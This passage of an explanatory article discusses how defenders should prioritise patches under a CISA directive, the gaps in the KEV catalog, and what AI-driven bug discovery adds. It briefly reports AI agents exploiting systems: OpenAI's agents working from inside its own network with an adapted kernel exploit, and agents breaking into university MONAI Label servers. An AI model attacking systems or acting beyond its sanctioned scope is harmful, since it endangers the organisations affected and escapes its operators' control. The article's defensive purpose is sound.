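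That is a fairly good answer, but it rests on one agency, and 1% of 500,000 instances would still leave 5,000 due within three days. CISA also did its analysis before the surge in disclosures that Epoch AI measured in July. Postponing minor updates doesn't help much if the delay comes from testing, or from a rule that a hospital's servers may restart only on Sundays.

The exposure rule makes the deadline easier to meet. An agency that can't update a server in three days can take it off the internet, which for the kernel flaw extends the deadline to 14 days. For many machines, then, agencies only have to patch or disconnect within three days, which seems achievable. The deadline is much harder to meet for a public service that has to stay online, and hardest when a small agency runs that service and has nobody trained to do the forensic work.

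### What the KEV catalog misses

The directive relies heavily on CISA's catalog, which is incomplete. CISA had listed only about a fifth of the flaws attackers used against VulnCheck's decoy servers in the first half of 2026. CISA was first to report exploitation of just 19 of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in that period. Two of the flaws missing from CISA's catalog are in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. VulnCheck watched attackers use them to break in, steal login details and install cryptocurrency miners.

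The effect of leaving a flaw off the list depends partly on whether the affected machine is exposed. If it is, and the flaw is automatable and gives total control, the agency still has three days to patch it, and the only difference is that it isn't told to look for intruders. If the same flaw is on an internal machine, the agency has 60 days instead of the three it would have if the flaw were listed.

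Some of the gap is also less serious than it looks. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalog are in website content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins, and an agency without such a website isn't affected if CISA leaves them out. VulnCheck sells information about exploits, so it benefits when people think the official list is inadequate. Still, its decoys are real vulnerable machines, and the attacks on them are good evidence.

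CISA's deadlines are maximums, so an agency can act sooner. It makes sense to treat reliable evidence of attacks from any source as a "yes" to the question about exploitation. VulnCheck offers a free version of its catalog, and some patching tools can read more than one list.

A harder problem is that the directive ignores exploit code until somebody is known to have used it. The kernel flaw's CVE record appeared on 4 July, and a public exploit existed by 19 July, when OpenAI's agents adapted it. CISA listed the flaw on 27 August. Assuming the same answers on automation and impact, an agency could have waited until then to patch a server that outsiders couldn't reach. OpenAI isn't a federal agency, but a rule based on public exposure would have done little to protect it anyway, because the agents were already inside its network.

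### An order for the questions

A defender outside government can use the directive's questions and add one about exploit code. It makes sense to start with what the defender can find out and change fastest.

1. *Who can reach the vulnerable machine?* Internet users are the obvious danger, but an organisation should also count its own AI agents, contractors and any other programs that run code it hasn't checked. If nobody untrusted can reach the flaw, the fix can usually wait.
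2. *Has anyone used the flaw?* The KEV catalog is the best starting point, followed by other catalogs and the maker's own statements. Recent attacks on similar organisations matter more than a single use inside a laboratory.
3. *Does a working exploit exist, and who has it?* An exploit that anyone can download is nearly as urgent as a known attack. One that only a laboratory or the maker holds gives defenders more time, though it proves that an attack is possible.
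4. *Can attackers automate the attack?* If they can, they may try every exposed machine on the internet within days. If each attack takes skilled work, a small organisation is less likely to be among the early victims.
5. *What would the attacker gain?* Total control is worse than partial control, and a machine that holds passwords or patient records is worse to lose than one that displays the canteen menu.

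Impact comes last because so many new flaws score highly on it. It is most useful for choosing between flaws that look equally likely to be exploited.

#### Where AI discovery adds information

A company that searches for bugs with AI agents often has working exploits as well as bug reports, so its findings help defenders most in judging whether an attack is practical. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel and built an exploit for each that gives full control of a machine. The search cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI's exploits show that attacks using these flaws are practical, which a traditional bug report might leave open.

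These flaws also show why it matters who holds the exploit. They let someone who can already run programs on a machine gain full control of it, so CISA would probably rate their impact as total but their exploitation as not automatable. On an internal server, the directive would let an agency wait for the next upgrade even after a fix came out. Waiting is reasonable while only OpenAI has the exploits, but it would stop being reasonable if a comparable model became public, because almost any criminal group can afford $1,280. However, that figure is an average over one very large search, and an attacker who wanted one particular flaw might pay much more or less.

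A cluster of AI-found bugs can also be a sign that a product has more of them. JFrog fixed one group of Artifactory flaws in July, a second in August that agents had been using, and a third later that month that outsiders soon attacked. An administrator who saw the first group could reasonably have expected more, which would be a reason to take the server off the internet or turn on automatic updates instead of planning each update separately.

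If an agent has carried out an attack, its logs can help show whether the attack can be automated. CISA answers "yes" only if attackers can reliably automate the whole attack. The agents that attacked universities through MONAI Label worked from a list of servers and chose their own methods, which is evidence that software can carry out most of an attack on that flaw. One success doesn't prove reliability, particularly as the same agents failed against most of their other targets. But CISA often assigns its values within an hour of publication, and it should change a "no" to "yes" if an agent later shows that the whole attack can be reliably automated. For a listed flaw with partial impact on an exposed server, that change would cut the deadline from 14 days to three.

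#### Where it adds nothing

Once a defender knows the answers to the remaining questions, the fact that AI found the flaw gives no further reason to hurry. Google's figure of 50% would help someone guess whether a flaw allowed remote code execution if they knew only that AI had found it, but a defender can usually look that up in the CVE record. The finder is also irrelevant to exposure, which depends entirely on the defender's own network.

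News coverage can make it harder to keep to this order. On 25 November, the daily security briefing *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace* (Bailey, 2026) led with the AI agents that had found and used the MONAI Label flaw. Its second story was a flaw in Drupal, a common system for running websites, that attackers were already using. Both flaws were in CISA's catalog. A university with a MONAI Label server on the internet should have started with the MONAI Label flaw, but most organisations have never installed that software, and any of them with a vulnerable Drupal site should have started there.
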